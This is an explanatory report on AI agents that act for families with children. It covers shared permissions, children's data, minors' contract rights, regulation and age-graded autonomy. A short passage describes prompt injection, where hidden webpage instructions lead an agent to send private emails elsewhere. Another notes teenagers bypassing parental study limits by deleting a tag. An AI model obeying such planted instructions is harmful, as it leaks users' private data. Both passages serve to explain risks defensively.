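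Smart-home researchers have found that a single set of permissions for a whole device works poorly for families. In 2018 Weijia He and colleagues surveyed 425 people about who should be able to do what with devices in the home. Respondents' answers depended on the user's relationship to the household and on the particular action, even when the device was the same. For example, a family might let a child play music through a speaker but not shop with it.

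Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner reported in 2019 that, in homes with several occupants, the person who installed the smart devices often had more control over them than everyone else. Whoever sets up a family agent might similarly be able to read messages or see purchases that belong to a partner or a teenager. A shared agent would need separate permissions for each person and a way to decide whose instruction to follow when two people disagree. For example, if Sam's sister asks the agent to keep a present secret and his father asks what it has ordered, it can't do what both of them ask.

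### Who protects a child's information?

A parent's agent can affect a child who never speaks to it. Google lets Spark work with a user's email, calendar, contacts and photos. In a family, these could include school reports, medical appointments and pictures of other people's children. Spark may pass on information that a website needs for a task, including details the user considers sensitive.

Google advises parents to tell their children not to type an address, school name or family information into Gemini. But the parents' own agent may have all three and can choose which websites to visit with them, so the information can still be shared outside the family even if the child follows the advice.

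Google also warns about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a webpage, email or document to mislead an agent that reads it. An agent looking for the date of Sam's party might find instructions to send private emails elsewhere. The parent may never see these instructions, because the attacker can make them invisible to people. Microsoft describes the same danger for its browsing agent, and also warns that using the agent for purchases and banking could lead to unauthorised actions.

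Microsoft says Copilot Tasks can take screenshots of the pages it uses and store them for a limited time. If a parent asks it to fill in a school form, the screenshots could include the child's name and class.

Companies also differ on whether they can use young people's conversations to improve their models. OpenAI allows this by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and the parent can turn it off. For an older version of Copilot, Microsoft promised not to train models on the chats of people under 18. Its guidance for the version released in August 2026 doesn't include that promise, but the practice may not have changed.

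A parent can reduce these risks by connecting the family's email or photos to an agent only when a task needs them, and by deleting the agent's saved browser data afterwards. The child doesn't get to make these decisions. Sam can't open his father's agent to see what information it has stored about him, and the seller who receives his address has no reason to ask whether he minds.

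## Can a child legally authorise an agent to act?

The seller who receives Sam's address may not realise that the buyer is a child. In the United States, England and most other common-law countries (those whose law grew out of English court decisions), a minor can make a contract and later cancel it, but an adult on the other side cannot. Buying through an AI agent probably doesn't remove this right, although it can make it harder to work out whose contract it is.

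### When can a minor cancel a contract?

In the United States, most contracts a minor makes are *voidable*, meaning they stand unless the minor cancels them. According to RVCC's *Chapter 8*, from a college textbook, the minor can cancel at any time before adulthood and for a reasonable time afterwards. The rule exists because minors have immature judgment and don't bargain with adults on equal terms. For contracts, adulthood begins at 18 in most states but at 21 in Mississippi, according to LibreTexts' *Capacity*.

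English law starts from a similar rule. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press explains that the contract binds the other party but not the minor, who can confirm it after turning 18. However, an English minor who has already paid can usually recover the money only if the seller supplied nothing in return. Online shops take payment in advance, so an English child who regrets buying a craft kit would do better to cancel the order within 14 days, as British consumers of any age can do with most online orders.

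The main exception covers *necessaries*, such as food, clothing and medicine, for which a minor has to pay a reasonable price. Without this exception, a shop might refuse to sell a teenager a winter coat on credit. A present for a friend is unlikely to count. In *Ryder v Wombwell* (1868), English judges decided that a silver goblet a wealthy young man had bought for a friend was not a necessary.

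Minors also can't cancel certain contracts that tend to benefit them. English law holds them to fair employment contracts, and some US states do the same for insurance, education or bank accounts. Leases and share purchases bind a minor until he or she ends them, including in Western Australia, according to that state's Law Reform Commission. New South Wales departs further from the general rule. Since 1970, its law has presumed that a contract binds a minor if it was for the minor's benefit when he or she made it.

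### What if someone else buys for the child?

In law, a person who acts for someone else is an *agent*, and the person they act for is the *principal*. An estate agent is an agent in this sense, and so is an employee who orders stationery for an office.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two kinds of authority that let a legal agent bind a principal. An agent has *actual authority* if the principal has given permission, directly or by implication. An agent has *apparent authority* if the principal's own words or conduct led the seller to reasonably believe the agent had permission.

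A minor gains no extra legal power by using an agent. According to *Sec. 6. General Rule As To Power To Be Principal*, part of an old legal treatise on Chest of Books, people who can't bind themselves by contract can't gain that power by employing someone else. If a 12-year-old asks her adult cousin to order a present in her name, she can still cancel the order.

Some courts went further and treated a minor's appointment of an agent as *void*, meaning that it never had legal effect. Chest of Books' *Sec 227 Contracts Of An Infant Which Have Been Held Void* describes a later tendency to treat the appointment as voidable instead. If the present never arrives and the appointment was void, the 12-year-old may have no contract with the shop and so no right to insist on delivery. If the appointment was voidable, she can insist on delivery or cancel.

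The result is different when the child acts for a parent. Minors can be legal agents, and USLegal's *Appointing an Agent* confirms that their acts as agents can bind the principal. If a father sends his 10-year-old to a shop with his card, the purchase is the father's contract, and he can't use the child's age to cancel it.

### Can software be a legal agent?

Under current law, a child cannot appoint an AI system as a legal agent. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a law textbook that a computer program cannot be one, even when it serves as a go-between. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that a legal agent agrees to work under the principal's control and only for the principal's benefit. Software does not make such an agreement. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI systems are not legal agents, although a few scholars have proposed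 treating them as "constructive agents".

US law has a separate category, the *electronic agent*, for software that acts without a person reviewing each step. It appears in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted, according to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Under *Section 14* of the Massachusetts version, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody looked at the terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI shopping agents can probably bind their users.

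The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, also recognises contracts that software helped to make. But TinyFish's *The Load Bearing Word* points out that the Act applies only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and doesn't explain what makes an action attributable.

Neither the *Maine Revised Statutes* nor UETA takes away a minor's right to cancel a contract. The Maine statutes leave the terms of an electronic contract to the ordinary law that applies to it, and UETA also keeps other applicable law in force. A child who can cancel an order she typed herself should therefore be able to cancel one her AI agent placed.

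Scholars disagree about how much courts should borrow from the law of agency. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) emphasises fairness to sellers. If principals could disown any purchase they disliked, they would keep the bargains and leave sellers with the losses. Kolt suggests a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, an agent whose user acts as an operator would be close to a tool, while one whose user acts as an observer would be more like an employee.

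The argument about sellers is weaker when the buyer is a minor, because the law already lets minors keep good bargains and cancel bad ones. But a shopkeeper can see that a customer is 9 and ask where her parents are, while a shop that sells to an AI agent may not learn the buyer's age until someone asks for a refund.

A human agent can also pay for a mistake. If the cousin spends more than the 12-year-old allowed and the 12-year-old doesn't have to pay, the shop can often claim the money from the cousin. An AI agent has no money, so the loss falls on the family, the shop or a company behind the agent.

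### Who pays for Sam's present?

The answer depends mainly on whose account the agent used and whether that person had given permission. The table applies the general US rules.

| How the agent bought the present | Whose contract is it? | Can anyone cancel because the child is a minor? | Who probably bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the child's own account and money | The child's | The child can | The shop if it gives a refund, otherwise the child |
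| With a parent's account and permission | Usually the parent's | No | The parent |
| With a parent's account but no permission | Unclear | Perhaps, if the contract is the child's | The parent, the shop or the card company |
| On a parent's own instructions | The parent's | No | The parent |

Suppose the child uses her own account, and the agent buys a $19 craft kit and signs her up for a free trial that later becomes a paid membership. She can cancel both because of her age, whereas an adult might have to prove that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

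But the kit is at Sam's house. In many states a minor has to return only what she still has, so the shop would owe her 19 dollars and might get nothing back. Other states let the shop deduct something for use or damage. In practice the shop already has her money, and few families would go to court over 19 dollars.

An adult whose agent makes the same mistake has weaker protection. UETA's rule on errors covers mistakes that people make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 10 kits instead of 1 at an automated checkout. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the rule also lets users reverse some of their own agents' purchases, but the rule doesn't clearly cover mistakes by the buyer's own agent. The buyer must also report the error promptly, try to return the goods and not have benefited from them, which is difficult once Sam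 has opened the kit.

The hardest case is a child who uses a parent's agent without asking. The shop can argue that the parent gave apparent authority because the order came through the parent's authenticated account. *Delegating to Machines* raises this possibility. The parent can reply that apparent authority depends on something the parent said or did, and that leaving a laptop open gives the shop no reason to believe a child has permission to spend money. Courts have not settled how these arguments apply to AI agents.

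Card rules may determine who pays before the question of authority is settled. US law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to 50 dollars. Under that limit alone, a parent could still owe all of a 19-dollar charge, but many card companies refund the full amount. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* warns that the retailer may bear the cost while the parties dispute what the agent was authorised to do.

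In the lawsuit *I.B. v. Facebook*, a mother had let her son charge 20 dollars to her card for credits in an online game. Facebook stored the card details, and the boy made more purchases, apparently believing he was spending the game's own currency. In 2012 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the argument that minors could cancel such purchases. The case later settled, so it didn't establish a general rule for children who use a parent's card.

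### The cases against Apple, Google and Amazon

The closest precedent for an AI agent that lets children spend comes from consumer protection law. Between 2014 and 2016, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, pursued three companies for charging parents for purchases that children made inside apps. It argued that charging account holders without their consent was unfair, so the cases did not depend on whether a child could legally make a contract.

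| Company | Outcome | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Settled in January 2014 | At least $32.5 million |
| Google | Settled in September 2014 | At least $19 million |
| Amazon | Lost in court in April 2016 | More than $70 million made available |

According to the FTC, Apple didn't tell parents that entering a password for one purchase allowed unlimited further charges for 15 minutes. Some children spent thousands of dollars. The settlement required Apple to get express, informed consent before charging for in-app purchases. Facing a similar complaint, Google agreed to give full refunds for children's unauthorised purchases (FTC, 2014).

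Amazon argued in court that a small link labelled "In-App Purchasing" gave parents enough warning, but the judge disagreed, according to the FTC. Fortune (2016) reports an estimated $86 million in unauthorised charges. The judge refused the FTC's request for a lump sum of $26.5 million and ordered Amazon to repay parents through a claims process instead. The judge also declined to ban similar conduct in future, and both sides dropped their appeals, according to Legal Newsline's *FTC, Amazon to drop appeals in 2016 mobile app case* (2017).

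Letting a parent approve an AI agent's whole plan with a single tap resembles Apple's 15-minute window. If courts apply the reasoning in the Amazon case, tapping a vague button such as "Continue with task" would not be enough to show consent to a charge.

The precedent is also harder to apply to AI agents. Apple, Google and Amazon each ran its own app store and handled the billing, so it was clear who had charged the parent. With an AI agent, one company may design the approval screen while an unrelated shop takes the money, and each could blame the other. Only the Amazon case produced a court ruling on liability, because Apple and Google settled.

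Joshua Wright, one of the four FTC commissioners who voted on the Apple settlement, opposed it. He argued that the FTC had not properly weighed the harm to a small share of customers against the convenience to everyone else. The same objection could apply to requiring an extra approval step for AI agents, since it would slow down every user. But a company could require that step only for minors' accounts.

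### Who can agree to the use of a child's data?

Buying a present also involves sharing personal data, and the age for agreeing to that is often lower than 18. Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), online services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, generally need verifiable consent from a parent before they collect the child's personal information. This requirement ends when the child turns 13.

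In the European Union, Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets 16 as the age at which a child can consent to an online service processing their personal data. Each country can lower the age to as little as 13. France chose 15, and Germany kept 16. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, uses 13.

Article 8 leaves national contract law unchanged, so these ages don't determine who can make a binding purchase. A 14-year-old in Britain can agree to let a company process her data and still not be bound by her order for a craft kit.

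COPPA also gives Sam little protection, because it covers information that services collect *from* children. If his father's agent gives a shop Sam's address, COPPA doesn't require anyone's consent. If a 10-year-old friend types the address into a service that COPPA covers, the service needs consent from the friend's parent, not Sam's.

The GDPR protects Sam's data whoever supplies it, but a company doesn't always need consent to use it. A shop could argue that it has a legitimate interest in using his address to deliver the parcel.

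### Europe's ban on exploiting children's vulnerability

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. The ban covers actions as well as conversation, but only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. It applies even if the company didn't intend this effect.

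The ban might well apply to a shopping agent that learns that 8-year-olds accept almost any offer with a countdown clock, and uses such offers to get hundreds of euros from each child. It would not apply to an agent that sent a child's parcel to the wrong Sam, because that mistake doesn't exploit the child's age. It probably wouldn't cover an unwanted 19-euro purchase either, because the loss is unlikely to count as significant harm.

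Other parts of the Act are unlikely to fill this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, to which most of its substantive duties apply. High-risk systems include certain safety components and systems for eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, but the list does not include buying presents. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

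### Do California's and New York's laws cover actions?

California and New York have passed some of the most detailed laws on minors and AI, but these laws mainly govern conversation. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates *companion chatbots*, which it defines as systems capable of meeting a user's social needs. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexual content. None of these rules concerns buying or sending anything.

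On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed a stricter law, SB 1119. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it has broad support, including from OpenAI. Under the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies will have to assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Most of the law's duties begin on July 1, 2027.

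New York's governor signed a separate law on October 28, 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists 12 kinds of chatbot feature that companies may not offer to minors, including pretending to be human, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

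The table applies both laws to the birthday errand, assuming that they cover the agent.

| What happens | California's SB 1119 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| The child talks to the agent for three hours | By default, one hour per session and two hours of chat a day | No time limit |
| The agent shops alone for three hours | The limits appear to count only the child's own use | No specific rule |
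| The agent shows an advertisement | It must carry a clear label, and the company can't use personal information from the chat to target it | No specific rule |
| The agent uses something personal the child said last week | Memory is off by default, with looser rules from age 16 | Banned |
| The agent pays without asking | No required approval step, but the company must assess and reduce foreseeable financial harm | No specific rule |

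The duty to assess and reduce financial harm is the part of SB 1119 most relevant to an agent's actions. A company that adds a payment tool to a companion chatbot should have to consider what happens when a 10-year-old uses it. The law also requires protective design features related to the risks the company identifies. These could include an approval step, but the law doesn't specifically require one.

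SB 1119 bans chatbots from asking a minor to spend money to maintain a relationship with the chatbot. It would not stop an agent that misunderstood a request from buying an unnecessary craft kit.

A family would also find it hard to enforce the duty when purchases are small, because minors can sue for financial harm only if they have lost more than $1,000. Public prosecutors don't face this minimum and can seek up to $5,000 per affected minor for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

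New York's law could limit some agents, apparently unintentionally. It bans companies from using personal information more than 12 hours after a child shares it, but a standing instruction to buy a craft kit when its price falls might depend on something personal that the child said yesterday. The ban seems aimed at emotional manipulation, and the text doesn't explain how it applies to errands. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck considers the banned features broadly worded and somewhat undefined.

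Whether these laws apply depends largely on how an agent talks. Under California's definition, a friendly chatbot with a payment tool could be a companion chatbot, while a plain shopping agent with the same tool probably would not be. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that the definition may also cover some ordinary virtual assistants.

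New York's wider definition includes any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover shopping assistants. The final law exempts systems that only provide information about a business's products, or that only improve efficiency, as long as they can't discuss anything else. A general chatbot that can also shop would therefore not be exempt.

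The timing in California may also leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes the 2025 law's special rules for known minors, including the break reminders, and doesn't delay the deletion. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the old rules could end six months before most of the new ones begin.

Other governments have concentrated on chatbots. LaCasse reports that 12 US states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026. California has also placed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes several proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by June.

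UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), a policy brief comparing six jurisdictions as of May 2026, also focuses on chatbots and companions. It finds that few jurisdictions have adopted rules specifically for chatbots, and urges governments to prevent harm instead of reacting to it. To prevent harm from an AI agent, rules would also have to apply before it pays or sends a message.

### Children's evolving capacities

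The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child takes a more gradual approach than contract or privacy law. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' responsibility to guide children in a way that fits their "evolving capacities". As children become more capable, they should need less direction and exercise more of their rights themselves.

In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child published General Comment 25, which explains how the Convention applies online. The committee observed that children can often act more independently of their parents online, and that the risks and opportunities change with age. General Comment 25 also covers AI and automated systems, but it was written before today's agents were available to the public.

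The committee advises that either the child or a parent give informed consent to data use, depending on the child's age and capacity, which is more flexible than a fixed age of 13 or 16. It also wants governments to ban companies from targeting children of any age for commercial purposes based on their actual or inferred characteristics. That advice would be hard to reconcile with an agent that recommended a seller's craft kit because it had inferred that a child was easily persuaded.

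The Convention can't settle a dispute over Sam's present. It places duties on governments, not directly on companies or parents, and General Comment 25 is guidance on how to carry out those duties. Neither document gives an age at which a child can approve a payment, or a way to test whether a particular child is ready. The United States signed the Convention in 1995 but is the only UN member that has not ratified it.

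## How much autonomy should an agent have at each age?

No known law or official guideline sets an age at which a minor may let an AI agent pay for something or write to another family. Campaigners, researchers and lawmakers have debated minors' use of AI, but they have mostly focused on chatbots. Their proposals take four approaches: barring minors, setting one minimum age, widening permissions in stages, or judging each child individually.

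### Keep minors out until agents are safe

The main argument for excluding minors is that companies should show a product is safe before children use it. The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, promoted a joint statement that 13 UN agencies and international organisations have endorsed. According to the foundation's *Children are not test subjects*, AI systems without rigorous safety testing must never "interact with or impact children". After testing ChatGPT for Teens, the Youth AI Safety Institute likewise called on OpenAI to pause marketing it and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer a safe version.

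Both demands would end once a product passed the right tests. Neither is specifically about agents, but the argument is stronger for agents than for chatbots because no known study has tested how well minors supervise an agent.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes blanket bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that bans cut young people off from useful tools and force companies to check everyone's age, and that children often get round the bans anyway. A ban could therefore leave the most determined children using a parent's account, with the least protection.

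Ambrose's case for access relies on the benefits of conversation, such as support at any hour. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit from letting a child's agent shop, so minors probably lose less by being kept away from payment tools than by being kept away from chatbots.

Excluding minors from using agents also does not protect Sam, because his father's agent would still handle Sam's address. Taken literally, the joint statement would require testing that agent too, because it affects a child.

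California's SB 1119 may encourage companies to exclude minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company that keeps minors off its companion chatbot only has to check ages and publish how it does so, while a company that admits them also needs risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits. Some companies that could build a safe product for teenagers may decide it isn't worth the cost.

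### Set one minimum age

In November 2025 the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a non-binding proposal to set a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Children aged 13 to 16 could still use them with a parent's consent. The Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* also lists AI agents among the tools that need urgent action, but the proposed age limit doesn't cover them.

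A fixed age limit is easy to understand and doesn't require anyone to assess a child's maturity, but a child's skill doesn't change on her birthday. If the law kept agents from everyone under 16, a 16-year-old would get the payment tool, the contact list and the browser all at once, with no experience of supervising how an agent uses them.

The digital-rights group EFF makes a different objection, to a US bill that would require parental involvement when minors use AI. It points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and says asking an AI assistant the same question should be no different. This is a good argument about AI that answers questions, but it doesn't extend to AI that takes actions, which could spend a parent's money or tell a stranger where Sam lives.

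Any age limit also depends on knowing who is underage. Ambrose opposes mandatory age checks for all users and prefers a "child flag", an optional setting that a parent turns on once per device and that apps must respect. California will require operating systems to collect a user's age at setup and send apps a more detailed signal. It will place each user in one of four age brackets: children under 13, 13- to 15-year-olds, 16- and 17-year-olds, and adults.

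The child flag would be enough to enforce a single age limit. With California's age brackets, a developer could also give a 14-year-old and a 17-year-old different permissions, but not a 5-year-old and a 12-year-old.

### Widen permissions in stages

5Rights Foundation's *Develop products that are age appropriate by design* applies the principle of evolving capacities to digital products. Increasing an agent's autonomy in stages fits that principle more closely than setting a single age does. For example, an agent might at first only search, and later make small purchases that the child approves.

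Nobody has tested stages like these for AI agents, but US states have used them for new drivers since 1996. Under *graduated driver licensing*, a beginner first drives only with a licensed adult, then alone with limits on night driving and teenage passengers, and finally with a full licence.

*Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (Masten, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) pooled 14 studies of these programmes. Crashes were 16% lower among 16-year-olds and 11% lower among 17-year-olds, with no reliable change at 18 or 19. Another analysis put the reductions at 22% and 6%. The studies compared places and periods with different laws, so other differences between them could explain part of the effect.

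Stricter rules may also move some of the danger to a later age. An earlier national study led by Masten, described in HealthDay's *Driving restrictions help prevent deadly crashes among 16 year olds*, found that in the states with the strictest laws, fatal crashes were 26% lower among 16-year-olds but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. If 18-year-olds have just over twice as many fatal crashes as 16-year-olds to begin with, the increase cancels out the reduction.

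One possible reason is that most states apply the stages only to people under 18. According to *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, some experts have suggested that this might encourage teenagers to wait until 18 to get a licence, to avoid the requirements and restrictions.

Northern Ireland's new driver licensing scheme avoids this gap by basing its stages on experience. 4ni's *Kimmins Meets St Colman's Students Ahead Of Graduated Driver Licensing Launch* (2026) says the scheme covers learners of any age whose provisional licence begins on or after October 1, 2026. They display a special plate for two years after passing the test, according to nidirect's *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers* (2026). An AI company could copy this by having every new user, including adults, approve each payment for the first few months.

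The comparison with driving has limits, because a learner supervised by a parent is already practising the skill she will later use alone. A child may tap "yes" on an agent's requests for three years and reach the next stage without ever having looked for a mistake.

Crashes are also hard to miss. Some states let drivers advance only if they have no crashes or convictions, and a clean record is reasonable evidence of safe driving. With an agent, a clean record could mean that the child caught every mistake or that nobody noticed any. The agent can also change overnight when its developer updates the model, while a family car stays much the same.

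Limits on an agent should be easier to enforce than limits on driving. Masten and colleagues note that a night-driving ban only helps if drivers know about it and obey it, and if the police enforce it. A developer can prevent an agent from making payments by leaving out the payment tool. But the developer has to put the limit somewhere the child can't change it. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that teenagers could leave the Study Hours their parents had set in ChatGPT by deleting "@study" from the start of a message.

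The most useful lesson from driving may be that the rules limit driving in dangerous conditions as well as by age. A 16-year-old with a restricted licence can drive alone to school in the morning but not take three friends out at midnight. Masten and colleagues couldn't work out how much each rule contributes, because too few studies had separated the rules' effects.

### Judge each child

Ambrose favours letting parents decide what each child is ready for, because they know their child's maturity and how the child plans to use a chatbot. But parents don't always take on that role. In a Common Sense Media (2026) survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

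Zhao, a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* that relying too heavily on protection can weaken children's autonomy. Zhao warns that assuming children can decide very little holds them back, while assuming they can decide everything overlooks their vulnerability.

Developers can't tell from this which controls to build. *Exploring a Design Framework for Children's Agency through Participatory Design* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes a workshop with designers committed to ethical AI for children. Many still struggled to see why agency mattered or how to put it into practice.

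English medical law offers a more concrete model. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five girls, challenged government guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to under-16s without their parents' consent. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two. Under the resulting *Gillick test*, a child under 16 can consent to a treatment if she has enough understanding and intelligence to fully grasp what it involves.

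The test applies to each decision separately, so the same 13-year-old might be able to consent to stitches but not to heart surgery. English law also combines the test with a fixed age by presuming that 16- and 17-year-olds can consent to medical treatment.

A similar test for agents would depend on whether this child understands this payment. But a doctor meets the patient, can question her, and has a duty to act in her interests. An AI company may never see the child and may earn money from the purchase. Doctors also assess a patient only when she needs treatment, while an agent could ask a child for approval several times a day.

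A child can also understand an agent's proposal without being able to supervise it. A patient has to understand the risks that a doctor explains, but a child supervising an agent has to notice mistakes that the agent hasn't mentioned. She could understand what a delivery address is and still approve the wrong one.

Refusals also need a different rule. English courts can override a minor's refusal of medical treatment, even if the minor understands the decision, because refusing can be fatal. Stopping a birthday order is rarely dangerous, so an agent should stop when a child of any age tells it to, without first testing her understanding.

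A better test of whether a child can supervise an agent would use practice errands. The child would see two versions of an order, one with a planted mistake, and say which one is wrong. A child who guesses would be right half the time, while a capable child might be right 80% of the time.

| Length of test | Pass mark | Guessing child passes | Capable child passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errands | 5 right | 3% | 33% |
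| 5 errands | 4 right | 19% | 74% |
| 20 errands | 14 right | 6% | 91% |

Five errands are too few to tell the two children apart reliably. Twenty work much better, but a 9-year-old may get bored, and a child who catches planted mistakes in craft kits may still miss a suspicious message.

### Which actions are risky?

A 16-year-old's agent can do more damage by sending one private message than a 9-year-old's agent can by searching for toys all afternoon. The limits on an agent's autonomy therefore have to depend on what it is about to do as well as on who is supervising it.

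Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that developers sort an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent can take *autonomous* actions by itself, can propose *advisory* actions but needs a person's approval to take them, and can never take *prohibited* actions, whatever its instructions. Following guidance from OpenAI, they relate risk to whether the agent can change data, whether the action is irreversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved.

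One example is an agent that helps a hospital send patients home. It can read a patient's chart and compare lists of medicines by itself. It can also draft instructions, but a clinician has to approve them, and it can never sign the discharge order.

The proposal isn't about children, and its advisory tier assumes that the person approving an action is competent to judge it. For an agent that acts for a minor, developers would need to split that tier into actions the minor can approve and actions that need an adult's approval. Four questions would help developers decide who should approve an action.

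- **Can anyone undo it?** A family can return a craft kit but can't take back an address.
- **What could it cost in the end?** The price on the screen may not include later charges.
- **Whom else does it affect?** A teenager can choose to risk her own 20 dollars. She can't make that choice for Sam when the risk is to his privacy.
- **Can the child tell if it went wrong?** She can see that a rattle is the wrong present, but not that a seller is dishonest.

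Price alone can be a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent should have. The average loss from a type of mistake is the chance that it happens, times the chance that the child misses it, times the cost when the child does. In an invented example, an agent picks the wrong kit in 4% of errands, the child misses this 70% of the time, and returning the kit costs 5 dollars. The average loss is 14 cents per errand (0.04 × 0.7 × 5).

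Now suppose the agent starts an unwanted free trial in only 1% of errands. The child misses it 90% of the time, and when that happens the family pays 15 dollars a month for a year before anyone notices. The average loss is 1.62 dollars per errand (0.01 × 0.9 × 180), more than eleven times as much, even though the trial costs nothing at first.

Arora and colleagues also want developers to ask whether a task needs an agent at all. Their reasons for not using one include that a simpler method already works, that nobody can verify the outcome, or that the action is irreversible or has high stakes. For a 5-year-old's present, a parent can show the child three pictures and then place the order, which is simpler than using an agent and works well.

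The proposal also covers change over time. In both examples, a new model has to pass tests of its limits before the agent goes back into use. The same rule would benefit a family that has learned to trust an agent with small purchases.

Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and worked through two examples, but they haven't yet tested the scheme on real systems. It is a sensible way to organise decisions about an agent, though there is no evidence so far that it prevents mistakes.

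### Sam's present at four ages

The table applies these ideas to the birthday errand. It is an illustration derived from the evidence, not an established standard. "D" marks a cell based partly on data about a related skill, and "J" marks one based on judgement.

| Step | Age 5 | Age 9 | Age 13 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the wish | Adult approves (D) | Child approves, after the agent asks about budget and date (J) | Teenager approves, after the same questions (D) | Teenager approves (J) |
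| Search | Agent alone, in shops an adult has chosen (J) | Agent alone, in shops an adult has chosen (J) | Agent alone (J) | Agent alone (J) |
| Compare and choose | Child picks from a few, adult approves (D) | Child approves, from a list with no recommendation (D) | Teenager approves (J) | Teenager approves, and the agent doesn't argue with a "no" (D) |
| Enter Sam's address | Adult approves (J) | Adult approves (J) | Adult approves, unless the family has used this shop and address before (J) | Teenager approves, or an adult if the seller is unfamiliar (J) |
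| Pay | Adult approves (J) | Adult approves (D) | Teenager approves up to 20 dollars at a familiar shop, otherwise an adult (J) | Teenager approves up to an agreed limit (J) |
| Message Sam's family | Adult approves (J) | Adult approves (J) | Teenager approves the exact text (J) | Teenager approves the exact text (J) |

Whatever the child's age, the agent could not start a subscription, save a new payment card or raise its own spending limit. It would also stop if it had found nothing suitable by an agreed date. These rules are judgements too.

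Only six of the 24 cells are based on data. For a 5-year-old, an adult approves the goal because the youngest children in Ellen Markman's experiment, who were about 6, often missed gaps in instructions. An adult also approves the choice of present. Children aged 4 and 5 trusted a voice assistant even about a stranger's personal details, so a 5-year-old might believe an agent that claimed to know what Sam likes. The child still picks from a few options. Oxford CCAI's *Designing for children’s autonomy in the age of AI (Part II)* suggests simple choices as a form of autonomy for younger children.

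For a 9-year-old, the agent lists presents without recommending one, because 7- to 9-year-olds often repeated wrong answers that robots had given. An adult approves the payment, partly because 6- to 10-year-olds in British focus groups knew less about promotions in games than about sharing personal information. They might therefore also fail to notice a free trial.

With a 13-year-old, the agent should ask about the budget, delivery and date, because French pupils aged 13 to 15 often sent a chatbot incomplete questions. With a 16-year-old, it should accept a refusal without arguing, because a robot talked most of the Swedish students in a geometry experiment out of a correct answer.

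These data support the safeguards more than the permissions. They show the mistakes children and teenagers make, but no experiment has shown that a 13-year-old can safely approve a 20-dollar payment. The 20-dollar limit is a guess about how large a mistake a family would accept, and a family with less money might reasonably choose 5 dollars.

A stricter table would require an adult for every address and message until 18, because mistakes there affect Sam's family as well as the teenager's. The argument for giving a 16-year-old more freedom is that she can already post a parcel or write to Sam's mother without asking anyone. The agent may make mistakes of its own, so she has to read the address and the exact text.

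### Do limits stop children from learning to supervise?

A child who never approves an agent's actions gets no practice at supervising it, and may be no better at this at 18 than she was at 9. The rise in fatal crashes among 18-year-old drivers may be a similar effect, although lack of practice is only one possible explanation.

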